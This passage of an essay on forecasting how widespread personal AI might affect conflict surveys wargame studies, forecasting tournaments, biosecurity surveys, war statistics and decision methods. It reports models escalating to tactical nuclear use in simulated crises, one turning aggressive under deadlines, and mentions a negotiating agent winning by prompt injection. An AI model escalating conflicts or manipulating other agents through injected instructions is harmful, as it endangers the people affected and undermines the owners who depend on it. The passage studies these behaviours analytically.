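Researchers have also tested how models behave when they play governments in a crisis. In an early study, published in 2024, Juan-Pablo Rivera and colleagues had eight copies of the same model run eight imaginary countries, which could negotiate, trade, build up their armies or attack. They tested five models this way, including GPT-4 and Claude 2. All five escalated at times, often in ways that were hard to predict, and they tended to get into arms races. In a few cases they used nuclear weapons.

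Newer models also escalated. In February 2026, Kenneth Payne of King's College London reported on 21 simulated nuclear crises between GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash. In 95% of the games, at least one side used tactical nuclear weapons, which are smaller and meant for the battlefield. All-out nuclear war was rare, but no model chose to give in, even when losing. GPT-5.2 was usually restrained when a game had no fixed end but became much more aggressive when it faced a deadline, so a short test without a deadline could have made it look safe.

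The models were playing games in which nobody would die, and their training data included a great deal of writing about nuclear strategy, much of which is about escalation. Neither study had people play the same games, so neither can show that AI is more warlike than human leaders. Max Lamparth and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models' choices broadly resembled the experts' but could be more aggressive.

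These games are about states, and most owners of a personal AI will never command an army. The games are more relevant to someone like a shipping company manager who thinks a rival is about to attack the company's computers, has until midnight to respond, and asks an AI what to do. Payne's result suggests that the same model might give calmer advice without the deadline, but nobody has shown that the result applies to commercial sabotage as well as nuclear war.

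### From a few hundred people to billions

Researchers can learn very little about the rarest and most dangerous people from trials with a few hundred volunteers. If one person in a million wants to cause an epidemic, the chance that a random group of 153 includes one of them is about 0.015%, and researchers wouldn't knowingly admit such a person anyway. Active Site's trial can provide an estimate of how much AI adds to ability, but Amodei's argument also depends on motive and persistence, and researchers can learn little about either from paid volunteers. A determined attacker might keep trying for years, or hire help that Active Site's participants couldn't have.

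Users also get better at using AI. In an essay published by METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems, one of the trial's researchers warns that trials may underestimate what a model can do in the real world. Participants may be slow to learn to use it, and others may take months to build tools that make it more useful. The researcher doesn't rule out that trials may instead overestimate what a model can do.

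Preparing the trial took four people more than a year, and four new leading models came out while it was running. The METR essay proposes running such trials about twice a year and tightening a model's safeguards if a trial finds a problem. It adds that this approach works only if a company can reverse a release, so a late result is much less useful for an open-weight model than for a hosted one.

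A tool's effects can change when everyone has it. In the negotiation competition, the agent that used prompt injection did well against opponents who mostly hadn't prepared for it. If millions of agents used the trick, owners would demand protection against it, and the advantage might disappear. Or people might keep developing new tricks and new defences indefinitely, with everyone paying for both. A competition with a few rounds can't show which would happen.

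Persuasion experiments that assign people a chatbot also can't show which one they would choose for themselves. In Costello's experiment, people who believed conspiracy theories heard from one AI that argued for the truth. Outside an experiment, they could ask a second AI to rebut the first, or choose one that already shared their views.

Opposed interests may matter even more than numbers. The employees in Anthropic's market were colleagues, and several asked their agents to be nice. Participants in the Habermas Machine experiments had no reason to lie about their opinions. If a city used such a system to decide where to build a prison, residents of each district would have a reason to exaggerate their objections, and their personal AIs could help them do it convincingly. A developer could have its agents submit a thousand opinions under false names. The system would then need to check who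 people were and whether they were sincere, which the experiments did not test.

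## How well experts have forecast such outcomes

No experiment can test how billions of people with opposing interests would get on with each other if they all had personal AI, so any answer has to rely partly on forecasts. People have been predicting how technology would change war for well over a century, but researchers only began to measure the accuracy of political forecasts systematically in the 1980s.

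### Predictions that technology would end war

In 1858, engineers completed the first telegraph cable across the Atlantic. In a book celebrating it, Charles Briggs and Augustus Maverick wrote that old hostilities couldn't survive once nations could exchange thoughts so easily. The cable stopped working within weeks. Less than three years later, the American Civil War began between two sides that shared a language and had been able to telegraph each other for years.

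The Nobel Peace Center's *The Woman Behind the Nobel Peace Prize* quotes a letter of about 1890 in which Alfred Nobel suggested to the Austrian peace campaigner Bertha von Suttner that his factories might "put an end to war even sooner than your peace congresses". He thought fear would make nations give up fighting once two armies could annihilate each other. The armies of 1914 could kill millions but could not annihilate each other quickly, and they fought for four years.

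H. G. Wells published his novel *The World Set Free* a few months before that war. In the novel, "atomic bombs" wreck most of the world's great cities in the 1950s, and the surviving leaders form a world government. Wells imagined the weapon three decades before anyone built it, but he was wrong about the politics, since governments kept their independence after Hiroshima and built more bombs. He was writing fiction, though, and might not have expected either the weapon or the world government.

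In 1997, Nicholas Negroponte, then director of the MIT Media Laboratory, made the bolder claim that the internet would "bring world peace by breaking down national borders" (Kluver, 2001, *New media and the end of nationalism*). He expected that children two decades later wouldn't know what nationalism was. In 2017, Alternative for Germany, the party whose Facebook page Müller and Schwarz studied, entered the German parliament for the first time.

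Nobel's reasoning resembles the hope that a balance of power will deter attackers, and Negroponte's resembles the hope that AI will make agreement easier. Writers keep repeating these predictions because they failed memorably, and a collection of famous failures can't show how often predictions that a technology will bring peace turn out wrong. Gloomy predictions fail too. Bill Joy thought molecular assemblers were quite likely by 2020, and nobody has built one.

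Many old predictions are also too vague to judge. Nobel gave no date, so someone could argue that nuclear weapons later proved him right, since the countries that have them have avoided all-out war with one another. Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, observes that such imprecision makes it hard to assess past long-range forecasts. Even a precise forecast may become impossible to check if governments stop collecting reliable figures on its subject.

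### How to score a forecast

Researchers avoid this problem by asking for a probability, a clear definition of the event and a deadline. They often use the Brier score, which is the square of the difference between the forecast and the result. The result counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Suppose you give a 90% chance that a ceasefire will last until June:

- If it lasts, your score is (0.9 − 1)² = 0.01.
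- If it breaks down, your score is (0.9 − 0)² = 0.81.

Lower scores are better, and someone who always answers 50% gets 0.25 every time. Exaggerating confidence worsens a forecaster's average score. If the real chance is 70%, a forecaster who says 70% will average 0.21 over many such questions, while one who says 100% will average 0.30.

A good score doesn't prove skill, because some questions are easy. Anyone can get a perfect score by predicting every month that Iceland will not declare war. To measure skill, researchers therefore test whether forecasters do better than simple rules, such as predicting that nothing will change or that events will happen at their usual rate (the base rate).

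### Political experts

The psychologist Philip Tetlock applied such scores to political experts in his book *Expert Political Judgment* (2005). He had collected their forecasts in the late twentieth century, mostly about events one to five years ahead. Specialists struggled to beat well-informed people from other fields, or to beat the base rate on questions about the economy and changes of leader or policy. Everyone's accuracy fell for events further in the future.

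The Long Now Foundation, which promotes long-term thinking, summarises Tetlock's book as showing that pundits predict no better than a "dart-throwing chimp". Tetlock rejects this summary. He also says the book contained no data on forecasts beyond five years, so it did not show that they are useless.

Tetlock had, however, asked a few people in 1988 and 1997 about events up to 25 years away, and by 2022 he could score their answers. *Long‐range subjective‐probability forecasts of slow‐motion variables in world politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2024) reports the results. One set of questions asked how likely each of about 20 countries was to test a nuclear weapon and declare that it had one. Another asked about changes to national borders, including successful secessions. The table shows the average Brier scores.

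| Subject | Years ahead | Experts on the subject | Other forecasters | Base rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread of nuclear weapons | 5 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.02 |
| | 10 | 0.03 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| | 25 | 0.05 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| Border changes | 5 | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.09 |
| | 10 | 0.07 | 0.07 | 0.11 |
| | 25 | 0.15 | 0.15 | 0.17 |

The base-rate column is a demanding standard because it uses the rate at which the events actually happened, which nobody could have known in advance. The nuclear experts still beat it comfortably at 10 and 25 years. On average, they gave a 72% chance to the countries that did go nuclear within 25 years and 9% to those that didn't, while the other forecasters gave 52% and 13%. One forecaster explained a 1997 forecast by saying that India and Pakistan were about to declare themselves nuclear powers and that North Korea was five to ten years away. India and Pakistan tested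 weapons the next year, and North Korea followed in 2006.

Experts on borders had no such advantage. Tetlock and colleagues suggest that people understand the engineering needed for a bomb better than the politics that break up a country. If so, expertise may be less help in forecasting whether personal AI would lead to conflict, because that depends heavily on politics.

The study is small and has other weaknesses, which the researchers acknowledge. Only 13 people took part in 1988 and 34 in 1997, and they spent about a minute on each country. The only countries that went nuclear were India, Pakistan and North Korea. The researchers also deliberately chose subjects that, unlike AI, change slowly, to give long-range forecasting a fair chance of success.

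In 1997 the same people also estimated the chance that someone would use a nuclear weapon in combat by 2022. Nuclear experts put it at 11%, and the others put it at 18%. The experts scored better because no one used one, but they would have scored worse if someone had. Nobody can tell from this one outcome whether the experts understood the danger better or were lucky.

The Brier score is also a poor guide to forecasts of rare disasters. Suppose one person gives a disaster a 1% chance, another gives it a 0.01% chance, and it happens. Their Brier scores are almost the same, 0.980 and 0.9998, although the first person's probability was a hundred times higher. Tetlock and colleagues recommend a logarithmic score for such questions, which uses the natural logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what happened. In this example, the penalties would be 4.6 and 9.2.

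### The 2022 tournament and AI progress

Tetlock later put together teams for a forecasting tournament run by IARPA, an American intelligence research agency, and found that some people forecast much better than others. Those with a proven record of unusually accurate tournament forecasts are called *superforecasters*. Choosing them improves accuracy by about 25% to 40%, according to research cited by Tetlock and colleagues, but that research covers short-range questions.

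The Forecasting Research Institute, with which Tetlock is affiliated, tried to find out whether this skill helps with much larger questions. Its Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament ran from June to October 2022, according to the institute's *Announcing "Forecasting Existential Risks"*. In the tournament, 169 superforecasters and experts in fields such as AI, nuclear war and pandemics answered 172 questions and tried to persuade one another. Some questions were about the next few years and others about threats to humanity's survival.

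By 2025, 38 of the questions had answers. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk* reports that both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the chance each group had given to what happened.

| AI result | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a test of competition mathematics | 9.3% | 21.4% |
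| Score reached on MMLU, exam questions from many subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, questions about long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |

The superforecasters did worse on all four. Perhaps this was because they tend to expect slow change, which usually makes their forecasts more accurate, and this subject was changing fast.

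The forecasters were too optimistic about some other technologies. Superforecasters expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, and experts expected $3.50, but it cost $7.50. Both groups also greatly overestimated how much carbon dioxide machines would remove from the air. Correcting for the AI result by assuming that technology always beats expectations would have made these forecasts even worse.

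Across all 38 questions, superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate, and both did much better than members of the public. But individually they were no more accurate than two simple rules, one that predicted no change and one that extended the current trend. The rules had an advantage because many of the questions were about rare events that didn't happen or things that change slowly. Taking the median of everyone's forecasts improved accuracy a great deal. The median may have been more accurate than the no-change rule, but it was no more accurate than the trend rule.

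People who scored well on the short-range questions were neither more nor less worried about catastrophe by 2100 than people who scored badly. The institute had hoped to use the scores to judge whose views on long-range dangers to trust, but this result meant it could not. Someone who cites "the superforecasters" on whether AI will cause a catastrophe is therefore relying on a reputation that they earned on other questions.

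### AI and epidemics

The Forecasting Research Institute then asked about a danger much closer to Amodei's. In *Forecasting biosecurity risks from large language models and the efficacy of safeguards*, 46 experts in biology and biosecurity and 22 leading generalist forecasters estimated the chance that people would cause an epidemic in 2028 that killed more than 100,000 people. Both attacks and laboratory accidents counted. The experts' median estimate was 0.3%.

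The experts also estimated how the risk would change if AI reached certain milestones. One was matching a top team of virologists on the Virology Capabilities Test, which covers how to fix experiments that have gone wrong. The median expert said this would raise the yearly risk to 1.5%. Most participants didn't expect it until after 2030. But when the institute and SecureBio tested OpenAI's o3 model in April 2025, a few months after the survey, they found it had already reached that level.

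By the median expert's reasoning, the risk was already about five times the baseline. A later survey suggests that people react less strongly to such news than they expect to. Parry, Williams and colleagues, in *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, asked 77 superforecasters, biosecurity experts and virologists a similar question after o3 had passed the milestone, and the median answer was again 0.3%. The comparison is inconclusive because the surveys had different respondents and the second also counted outbreaks that did $1 trillion of damage. The respondents also disagreed enormously, with a quarter putting the risk at 0.005% or less and another quarter at 1% or more.

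The second survey mainly tested whether people could predict the result of Active Site's laboratory trial. This time the forecasters overestimated how much AI would help. The median forecast was that 27% of the novices with AI would finish the core tasks, but 5.2% did. For the novices with only the internet, the forecast was 12% and the result was 6.6%.

Superforecasters came closest, with forecasts of 16% and 8%. Virologists were furthest off, at 40% and 30%, perhaps because experienced people forget how hard the work is for a beginner. But the groups were small, and the differences between them could be due to chance. After learning the result, 26 people lowered their estimate of the risk of an outbreak, 30 didn't change it and nine raised it. The median fell from 0.3% to 0.2%.

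Forecasters therefore underestimated how well AI would do on tests and overestimated how much it would help people in a laboratory. Both errors matter for Amodei's argument, which depends on whether novices can use AI's knowledge to do what they otherwise couldn't. A forecaster who corrected only for the first error would have predicted a larger effect in the trial, which would have been even further from the actual result.

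The first study also covered remedies. If AI enabled half of non-experts to make a living influenza virus, the median expert thought the yearly risk would be 1.25%. It would fall to 0.4% if the law required suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen customers and orders, and if the leading models had closed weights and safeguards against jailbreaking. These estimates support controls on dangerous materials, which both Amodei and Zuckerberg want, and limits on open-weight models, which Zuckerberg opposes. But nobody has yet been able to check whether experts judge such remedies well.

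### The Rees and Pinker bet

Two scientists had already bet on this kind of danger. Martin Rees, an astronomer and former president of the Royal Society, predicted that a single instance of "bioterror or bioerror" would cause a million casualties within six months, and that those six months would begin before the end of 2020. He made the prediction on Long Bets, a website for public wagers. In 2017 Steven Pinker, a Harvard psychologist known for his books on the decline of violence, bet $400 against him, with the winnings to go to charity.

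In *Martin Rees and Steven Pinker* (2021), an article the two wrote together, Rees describes a bet that he fervently hoped to lose. He expected that by 2020 thousands or even millions of people would be able to cause a biological catastrophe. He worried about lone individuals as well as terrorist groups, and about "bioerror", an accident with the same effect as an attack. Pinker argued that few people want senseless destruction, and that only a fraction of them have the knowledge, skill and discipline to engineer a disease. Amodei later started from the same two factors, motive and ability, and asked what happens when AI supplies the skill.

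Then Covid-19 killed well over a million people in the second half of 2020. The terms excluded natural pandemics, so Pinker had won if the virus had jumped from animals to people, and Rees had won if it had escaped from a laboratory in Wuhan. When the bet fell due in January 2021, most experts favoured an animal origin, but the two men immediately agreed that the evidence wasn't good enough and put off the decision.

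In 2022 Rees and Pinker agreed on a rule, taken from a question on the forecasting website Metaculus. Rees would win if, by the end of 2024, at least two of 11 listed public health agencies had stated that a laboratory origin was more likely than not. Matt Ridley, a science writer who thinks the virus probably came from the laboratory, complained that this almost guaranteed the wrong result. One of the agencies was China's, another no longer existed, and most of the others had expressed no view. Metaculus' *Before January 1, 2025, will at least two public health agencies claim* (2020) resolved to "No" on 2 January 2025, so Pinker won.

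By then, both men leaned towards a laboratory origin, which would mean Rees should have won. Rees told Ridley that the odds had tilted that way, and Pinker put the chance at 60%. In *Betting men*, a letter to *The Spectator*, Pinker (2024) explained that a scientist should keep taking account of new evidence, while a bet needs a fixed test and a deadline. He added that his victory would not resolve the scientific question.

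The origin of COVID-19 remains unresolved. A few weeks after the deadline, the CIA reanalysed old intelligence and concluded with low confidence that a laboratory origin was more likely. Officials said the debate might never end because China would not cooperate, according to Fortune (2025). In June 2025, a group of experts advising the World Health Organization reported that most of the published scientific evidence supported an animal origin. Members of the group explain in *COVID’s origins* that they can't be certain without more data.

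Scott Alexander used a different rule for his own bet on the subject. He and his opponents agreed to settle it by whether new evidence over two years moved superforecasters towards the laboratory theory. It didn't, and he won $250,000, as he reports in Astral Codex Ten's *Open Thread 446*. A rule like this always produces an answer, but it rewards people for predicting what forecasters will think, which may differ from what happened.

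Bets on AI and conflict could run into the same difficulty. It would be easy to settle a bet on how many reports of unauthorised access Japan's regulator receives, but not one on how many of those attacks used AI, because the regulator doesn't record that. If a bad epidemic began tomorrow, investigators might not be able to tell whether somebody had made the virus, let alone whether a personal AI had helped.

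### Forecasts with and without a record

Forecasters build a record by answering many clearly defined questions and soon learning whether they were right. The combined judgement of experienced forecasters has earned some trust on questions like whether a ceasefire will last six months, although assuming the current trend will continue may work as well. For longer periods, the best evidence is the small study of nuclear weapons, but its questions about borders show that success on one subject may not carry over to another.

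Nobody has a comparable record on the yearly risk of a man-made epidemic or will get one soon. Suppose one expert puts the risk at 0.3% a year and another at 1.5%. The first would expect ten years without an epidemic 97% of the time, and the second 86% of the time, so ten quiet years would barely favour the first. About 190 quiet years would be needed to make the record ten times as likely under the lower estimate as under the higher one. A single epidemic would be stronger evidence than a quiet year, because it is five times as likely in any given year under the higher estimate.

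Forecasts of whether wide distribution of AI will make societies more peaceful also have no track record, because no society has yet had such distribution in the strict sense. Forecasters can still build a record on smaller questions that bear on the answer. For example, they could predict how many reports Japan's regulator will receive next quarter, or how novices would do if Active Site repeated its trial. Parry and colleagues have already asked the second question, and their respondents' median forecast is that 7% of novices with AI would finish the core tasks if the trial used 2026 models, rising to 11% in 2030.

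More results from the 2022 tournament are due in 2030. One question is whether Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. Superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and experts gave it 9%. If he does, the experts will have a better Brier score than the superforecasters (0.83 against 0.98, where lower is better), but both groups will have done far worse than someone who answered 50%.

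## Why these outcomes are hard to forecast

Decades of practice would make it only somewhat easier to forecast how widely available AI affects a society. People will invent things that nobody can describe yet, one war can kill more people than hundreds of others combined, and people change their behaviour when they hear a forecast. AI also helps both attackers and defenders, and "peace" can mean many things. Some of these obstacles limit prediction much more than others.

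### Future inventions

The philosopher Karl Popper argued in *The Poverty of Historicism* that no scientific method can predict the course of history, because the growth of knowledge strongly influences history and no such method can predict how knowledge will grow. Naimisha Forest's *Can we predict the future course of history?* quotes his outline of this argument from the 1957 preface.

Popper thought it was impossible, "for strictly logical reasons", to predict future scientific discoveries. Anyone who could say today exactly what scientists will discover in 2030 would already have discovered it. A military planner in 1930 could have estimated how far bombers would fly in 1945, but could not have worked out how to build the atomic bomb, because Szilard didn't think of the chain reaction until 1933.

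Popper argued that no one can know a discovery before it is made, but people can still guess roughly what a discovery will do. H. G. Wells imagined atomic bombs in 1914 without knowing how to make one, and someone can reasonably expect AI to find new ways of breaking into computers without being able to name any of them. Popper also accepted that people can predict what will happen under stated conditions, as economists try to do.

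People can sometimes predict the pace of progress too. Bengio and colleagues report that when developers train a model with ten times as much computing power, its performance tends to improve by a predictable amount, even if nobody knows beforehand what it will learn. But this observed pattern could break down, and small differences in pace compound. They also cite research suggesting that the computing power needed for a given ability falls about threefold a year, though it could be anywhere from twofold to sixfold. Over four years, that is a fall of between 16-fold and about 1,300-fold, and the difference could determine whether a model that now needs a data centre will run on a home computer.

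Popper's argument therefore matters most for forecasts that depend on a particular discovery, such as a cheap defence against engineered diseases. It hardly affects a forecast of how many tenants will sue their landlords next year.

### Rare, very large wars

Most wars are tiny compared with the largest. In *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars*, Clauset, Walter and colleagues (2025) report a median of 7,900 battle deaths for wars between states since 1823, and 16.6 million for the Second World War. Battle deaths follow a *heavy-tailed distribution*, in which rare, very large events account for much of the total.

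If human height followed this pattern and the average stayed the same, about 180 million Americans would be 17 centimetres tall and one would be as tall as the Empire State Building (Clauset, 2019, *On the frequency and severity of interstate wars*). Anyone who estimated the average height in that population by measuring a few thousand people would probably get it badly wrong.

In the 1940s, the meteorologist Lewis Fry Richardson found a heavy tail in records of wars. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset tested this finding in 2018 on 95 wars between states from 1823 to 2003. Among wars with at least 7,061 battle deaths, the probability of a war with x deaths was roughly proportional to x^−1.53. By this formula, of every 100 wars that kill at least 10,000 people in battle, about 30 would kill at least 100,000, and about nine would kill at least a million.

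Clauset asked whether the "long peace" since the Second World War is a trend or luck. He counted a war as large if it killed at least 26,625 people in battle, which put it in the top quarter of wars by battle deaths. Nineteen large wars began between 1823 and 1939, or one every 6.2 years, but only five began between 1940 and 2003, or one every 12.8 years.

He then simulated histories in which the underlying risk never changed, keeping the starting year of each real war and drawing its size at random from the actual sizes. About 62% of these histories contained a period of at least 64 years with no more than five large wars. If the risk is constant, any century has a 43% chance of a war with at least as many battle deaths as the Second World War.

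The long peace since the Second World War would have to last at least another 100 to 140 years to become a statistically significant trend, according to University of Colorado Boulder's *Nothing unusual about 'the long peace' since WWII* (2018). Even if there had been no large wars after 2003, the wait would be only a few decades shorter. In Nautilus' *Why Our Postwar Long Peace Is Fragile*, Clauset says a model that included who fought, where and why might shorten the wait.

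The 62% figure makes the long peace look more ordinary than it was, because it is the chance of such a quiet period at any time in 181 years. People had particular reasons to expect a change after 1945, including nuclear weapons and the United Nations, so the chance of a quiet period in those specific years is more relevant. At the average rate for the full 181 years, about 8.5 large wars would begin in any 64 years, and the chance of five or fewer is roughly 15%. That is still well above 5%, the level below which researchers usually rule out luck.

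Clauset's results show that any change wasn't dramatic, but there may still have been a smaller one. *Decline of war or end of positive check?* (van Weezel, 2020) lists studies that find a change around 1950 or 1965. People have mistaken a quiet period for a trend before. *Forecasting* (2020), a survey of forecasting methods, quotes the Victorian historian Henry Thomas Buckle, who thought wars were clearly becoming rarer because his country had been at peace for nearly forty years before the latest war began.

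The final size of a war is hard to forecast even after the fighting starts. Clauset and colleagues found that deaths in a conflict can rise tenfold or even a hundredfold from one year to the next, and that an equally large fall is about as likely. The Chinese civil war killed more than a million people in battle between 1946 and 1949, while one rebellion in Ethiopia killed about 650 in 25 years.

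Large wars are rare, so if everyone had personal AI and 20 years passed without one, the war record alone couldn't show whether AI had made the world safer. Common events are much easier to study. In a country with 50,000 burglaries a year, police can tell within months whether the number has fallen by a tenth, though they may not know why.

### Reactions to forecasts

Unlike a weather forecast, a forecast about people can change what it predicts. In the 1990s, programmers warned that many computers would fail on 1 January 2000 because they stored years as two digits. Governments and companies spent hundreds of billions of dollars on repairs, and few important systems failed. The warning was at least partly *self-defeating*, meaning it prompted the repairs that made it false. But some countries that spent much less also had little trouble, so the warning may have been exaggerated as well.

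A forecast can also be *self-fulfilling*. In the late 1950s, American politicians warned that the Soviet Union would soon have far more long-range missiles than the United States, though the United States was ahead. The warning helped persuade the United States to build about a thousand new missiles. The Soviet Union then expanded its own force, partly in response and partly because of the Cuban missile crisis, and by the early 1970s it had more long-range missiles than the United States.

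Warnings about AI could make cyberattacks less likely or more likely. If officials announce that AI will soon find most software flaws, companies may hurry to repair them. But Andrew Lohn, a researcher at Georgetown University, points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance* (2025) that attackers who expect those repairs may strike sooner, while the flaws they know about still work. They would have less reason to rush if AI also made new flaws easy to find. Lohn adds that defenders might shut down a service because they fear an attack, so a warning could cause disruption even if nobody attacks.

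A forecaster can sometimes allow for how people will react to a forecast. Suppose hackers would break into 60% of a country's clinics next year if nobody published a forecast. If someone does publish one, clinics improve their security, and the percentage broken into falls by half the percentage forecast. A forecast of 60% would then lead to break-ins at only 30% of clinics, while a forecast of 40% would lead to break-ins at 40% and so be correct. But the forecaster must know how strongly people will react, and nobody has measured that for warnings about AI.

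Self-fulfilling forecasts are harder to handle because more than one of them can be correct. If the two shipping companies in the earlier example both expect peace, neither prepares an attack, but if both expect an attack, both prepare one and each sees the other's preparations as proof that it was right. A forecaster who knew everything about their technology still couldn't tell which would happen.

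### Effects in opposite directions

Lohn collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage in cyber conflict and nine that defenders do. Attackers need only one success and can choose when to strike. Defenders design their own networks, can monitor activity on them, and greatly outnumber attackers.

AI could change many of these advantages, sometimes helping attackers and defenders at once. With an expert AI, a small clinic might protect itself as well as a large company does today. But people in the field commonly believe that the best attackers can break into any target if they have enough time, and AI could greatly increase the number of attackers with that level of skill. The result would depend partly on how many undiscovered flaws were left. Lohn calls his assessments preliminary and concludes that there is "no single answer" to whether AI will favour attack or defence.

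Even if experts knew the direction of each effect, they might not know whether together they would increase or reduce harm. Suppose AI multiplies the number of attacks by somewhere between two and four, and cuts each attack's chance of success to between a quarter and a half of what it was. The number of successful attacks could then halve, double or stay the same.

Bengio and colleagues write that new defensive uses of AI may shift the balance between attackers and defenders "in sometimes unpredictable ways", because the same tools often help attackers. The balance also depends on decisions not yet made, such as who gets access to models and which research receives funding. For example, there are no standard quality checks for AI security tools, which makes it hard for a hospital to adopt one, while an attacker can use AI without waiting for such checks.

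Large effects in opposite directions can also cancel out. Since 1823, the world's population, weapons, trade and number of countries have changed enormously, yet the pattern of wars in Clauset's data looks much the same. He suggests some changes may have offset others, but calls the stability a mystery.

Research can reduce this kind of uncertainty, especially for one type of attack at a time. In the example with invented numbers, evidence that attacks would at most double would show that successful attacks wouldn't increase.

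### Vague questions

Nobody can check a forecast that personal AI will bring peace without first deciding how to measure peace. There were 182 armed conflicts in 2017, the most in any year from 1990 to 2017, according to *Estimating indirect mortality impacts of armed conflict in civilian populations*. Yet fewer people died in battle than in the 1990s. A forecast of a more peaceful world would therefore have been correct if judged by battle deaths, but not if judged by the number of conflicts.

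A forecast also depends on how severe a conflict must be to count. Researchers record threats and clashes that kill fewer than 1,000 people separately from wars between states, as *Testing the power-law hypothesis of the interconflict interval* explains. If AI made governments threaten each other more often but fight less, the first count would rise and the second would fall.

Dividing deaths by population can also change the answer. If wars had killed 100,000 people in 1950, when the world had about 2.5 billion people, the rate would have been four deaths per 100,000. The same number of deaths today would be about 1.2 per 100,000. Clauset warns that population has grown so much that this calculation nearly always makes violence appear to decline. People will still prefer the rate to the total if they care more about each person's risk than about the number of victims.

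"Access" also needs a precise definition, since Bengio and colleagues distinguish seven levels of access to a model, from completely private to fully open. A forecaster could instead answer a question such as "By the end of 2030, will at least half of adults in Kenya own a device that can run a model as good as the best public model of 2029?" Someone would still have to choose how to test whether one model is "as good as" another.

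Even technical terms can be vague. Lohn notes that the offence-defence balance could refer to money, damage, stability or inconvenience, and he doubts that a single definition is possible. A definition based on money would still need better data, because he and his colleagues had earlier collected estimates of an attack's cost that differed by a factor of a million.

Vagueness is the easiest of these obstacles to reduce, but a precise question may leave out something people care about, such as whether they live in fear of their government.

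### Planning without a reliable forecast

People who can't say whether personal AI will bring peace can still make *conditional forecasts*, which state what will probably happen if some condition is met. For example, the biosecurity experts surveyed earlier estimated the risk of an epidemic with and without DNA screening. Such forecasts suit questions that depend on decisions nobody has made yet. Their weakness is that if a government introduces screening, nobody will observe what would have happened without it.

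People can also look for early signs of which future is coming. In February 2026, Bengio and colleagues presented four scenarios for 2030, in which AI progress stalls, slows, continues at its recent pace or accelerates. They recommend tracking how well models do real tasks, how quickly algorithms improve and whether new kinds of ability appear. Models released since then have made a stall very unlikely. For cyberattacks, useful signs would include how soon attackers exploit a newly published flaw and how long clinics take to install the fix.

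People have to make some decisions before such signs appear. *Robust decision making* means looking for a policy that works acceptably in many possible futures, instead of the one that works best in the future that seems most likely. Researchers at RAND developed the method using computer simulations of very many futures, but three are enough to show how it works.

Suppose a health authority wants to protect its clinics from cyberattacks. It can buy nothing, buy an AI system that defends the clinics automatically, or pay for offline backups and train staff to work on paper. The table shows the total cost of each choice in millions of dollars, including the damage from attacks.

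| Choice | Attacks stay at today's level | Attacks surge and the AI defence works | Attacks surge and hackers trick the AI defence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Buy nothing | 2 | 30 | 30 |
| AI defence | 6 | 8 | 35 |
| Backups and training | 5 | 13 | 13 |

Backups are the cheapest choice in only one of the three futures, but in the other two they cost at most $5 million more than the cheapest. Each of the other choices could cost $22 million more than the cheapest, so backups are the robust choice.

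The authority can also work out what forecast would change its mind. If attacks surge, the AI defence costs $5 million less than backups when it works and $22 million more when it fails, so it is cheaper on average only if its chance of working is above about 81%. The authority needs to know only whether the chance is above that figure.

The same reasoning often favours reversible decisions, such as offering a model in hosted form before publishing its weights. Waiting also has a downside, because a few companies keep control of the best models in the meantime. A robust plan has to account for the possibility that those companies abuse that control, and for the possibility that criminals misuse a model that anyone can download.

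Robust decision making protects people only against the futures they have thought of. If nobody had told the health authority that hackers might trick the AI defence, the table would not have its last column. The AI defence would then never cost more than $4 million above the cheapest choice, and the authority would buy it.

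## The argument that open discussion is the best method available

The health authority could avoid a bad purchase only if somebody told it that hackers might trick the AI defence. One way to learn of such gaps is open discussion, in which anyone may state a view in public, give reasons for it and criticise other people's views. The argument that this is the best method available for thinking about personal AI and conflict has four steps:

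1. Nobody can reliably forecast how wide distribution of AI will affect conflict.
2. The knowledge that bears on the question is scattered among many people.
3. Mistakes come to light when critics are free to speak.
4. Open discussion therefore finds and corrects mistakes better than any closed method.

The forecasting record supports the opening claim, but it also weakens the case for discussion, since people arguing in public can't predict 2035 any better than a panel of experts can. The argument is plausible only if discussion has the more modest aim of finding false claims and missing possibilities before people act.

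### Scattered knowledge and free criticism

The economist Hayek (1945) argued in *The Use of Knowledge in Society* that the facts needed to plan an economy exist only as "dispersed bits of incomplete and frequently contradictory knowledge" held by separate people. The same seems true of the facts about AI and conflict. A virologist knows how often laboratory work fails, a detective knows how gangs recruit, and the receptionist at a rural clinic, whom a panel of experts might never think to ask, knows how long a security update waits before anyone installs it.

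Hayek's remedy was prices, though. If a tin mine closes, the price of tin rises, and thousands of manufacturers use less without knowing why or discussing it with anyone. His essay supports the claim that a central planner knows too little, but it doesn't show that open discussion is the best way to gather what people know.

John Stuart Mill defended free criticism in the second chapter of *On Liberty* (1859). He argued that anyone who silences an opinion assumes they can't be wrong, though the opinion may be true. He thought that our best-supported beliefs rest only on "a standing invitation to the whole world to prove them unfounded". Even if the accepted view is entirely true, he added, people who never hear it challenged forget the reasons for it. He also argued that a mostly false opinion may contain some truth that the accepted view lacks. That point fits this dispute well, because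 Zuckerberg may be right about software and Amodei about disease.

Karl Popper saw criticism as central to science. He thought scientists learn by proposing theories and trying hard to refute them, because the next observation could refute a theory no matter how many earlier ones agreed with it. In *The Open Society and Its Enemies*, he imagined a Robinson Crusoe who builds a laboratory on his island and reaches the same results as modern science. Popper thought this still wouldn't quite be science, because nobody else could check Crusoe's work for his prejudices. Similarly, when a company assesses its own AI model in private, outsiders can't check the assessment for the company's biases.

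Critics also need evidence to test a claim, and it can take a long time to arrive. Popper's method of open criticism corrected Lott and Mustard's claim that right-to-carry gun laws reduce violent crime, but this took about two decades. Many states loosened their gun laws in the meantime, and the correction did not necessarily lead them to reverse those changes.

### Diverse groups and able individuals

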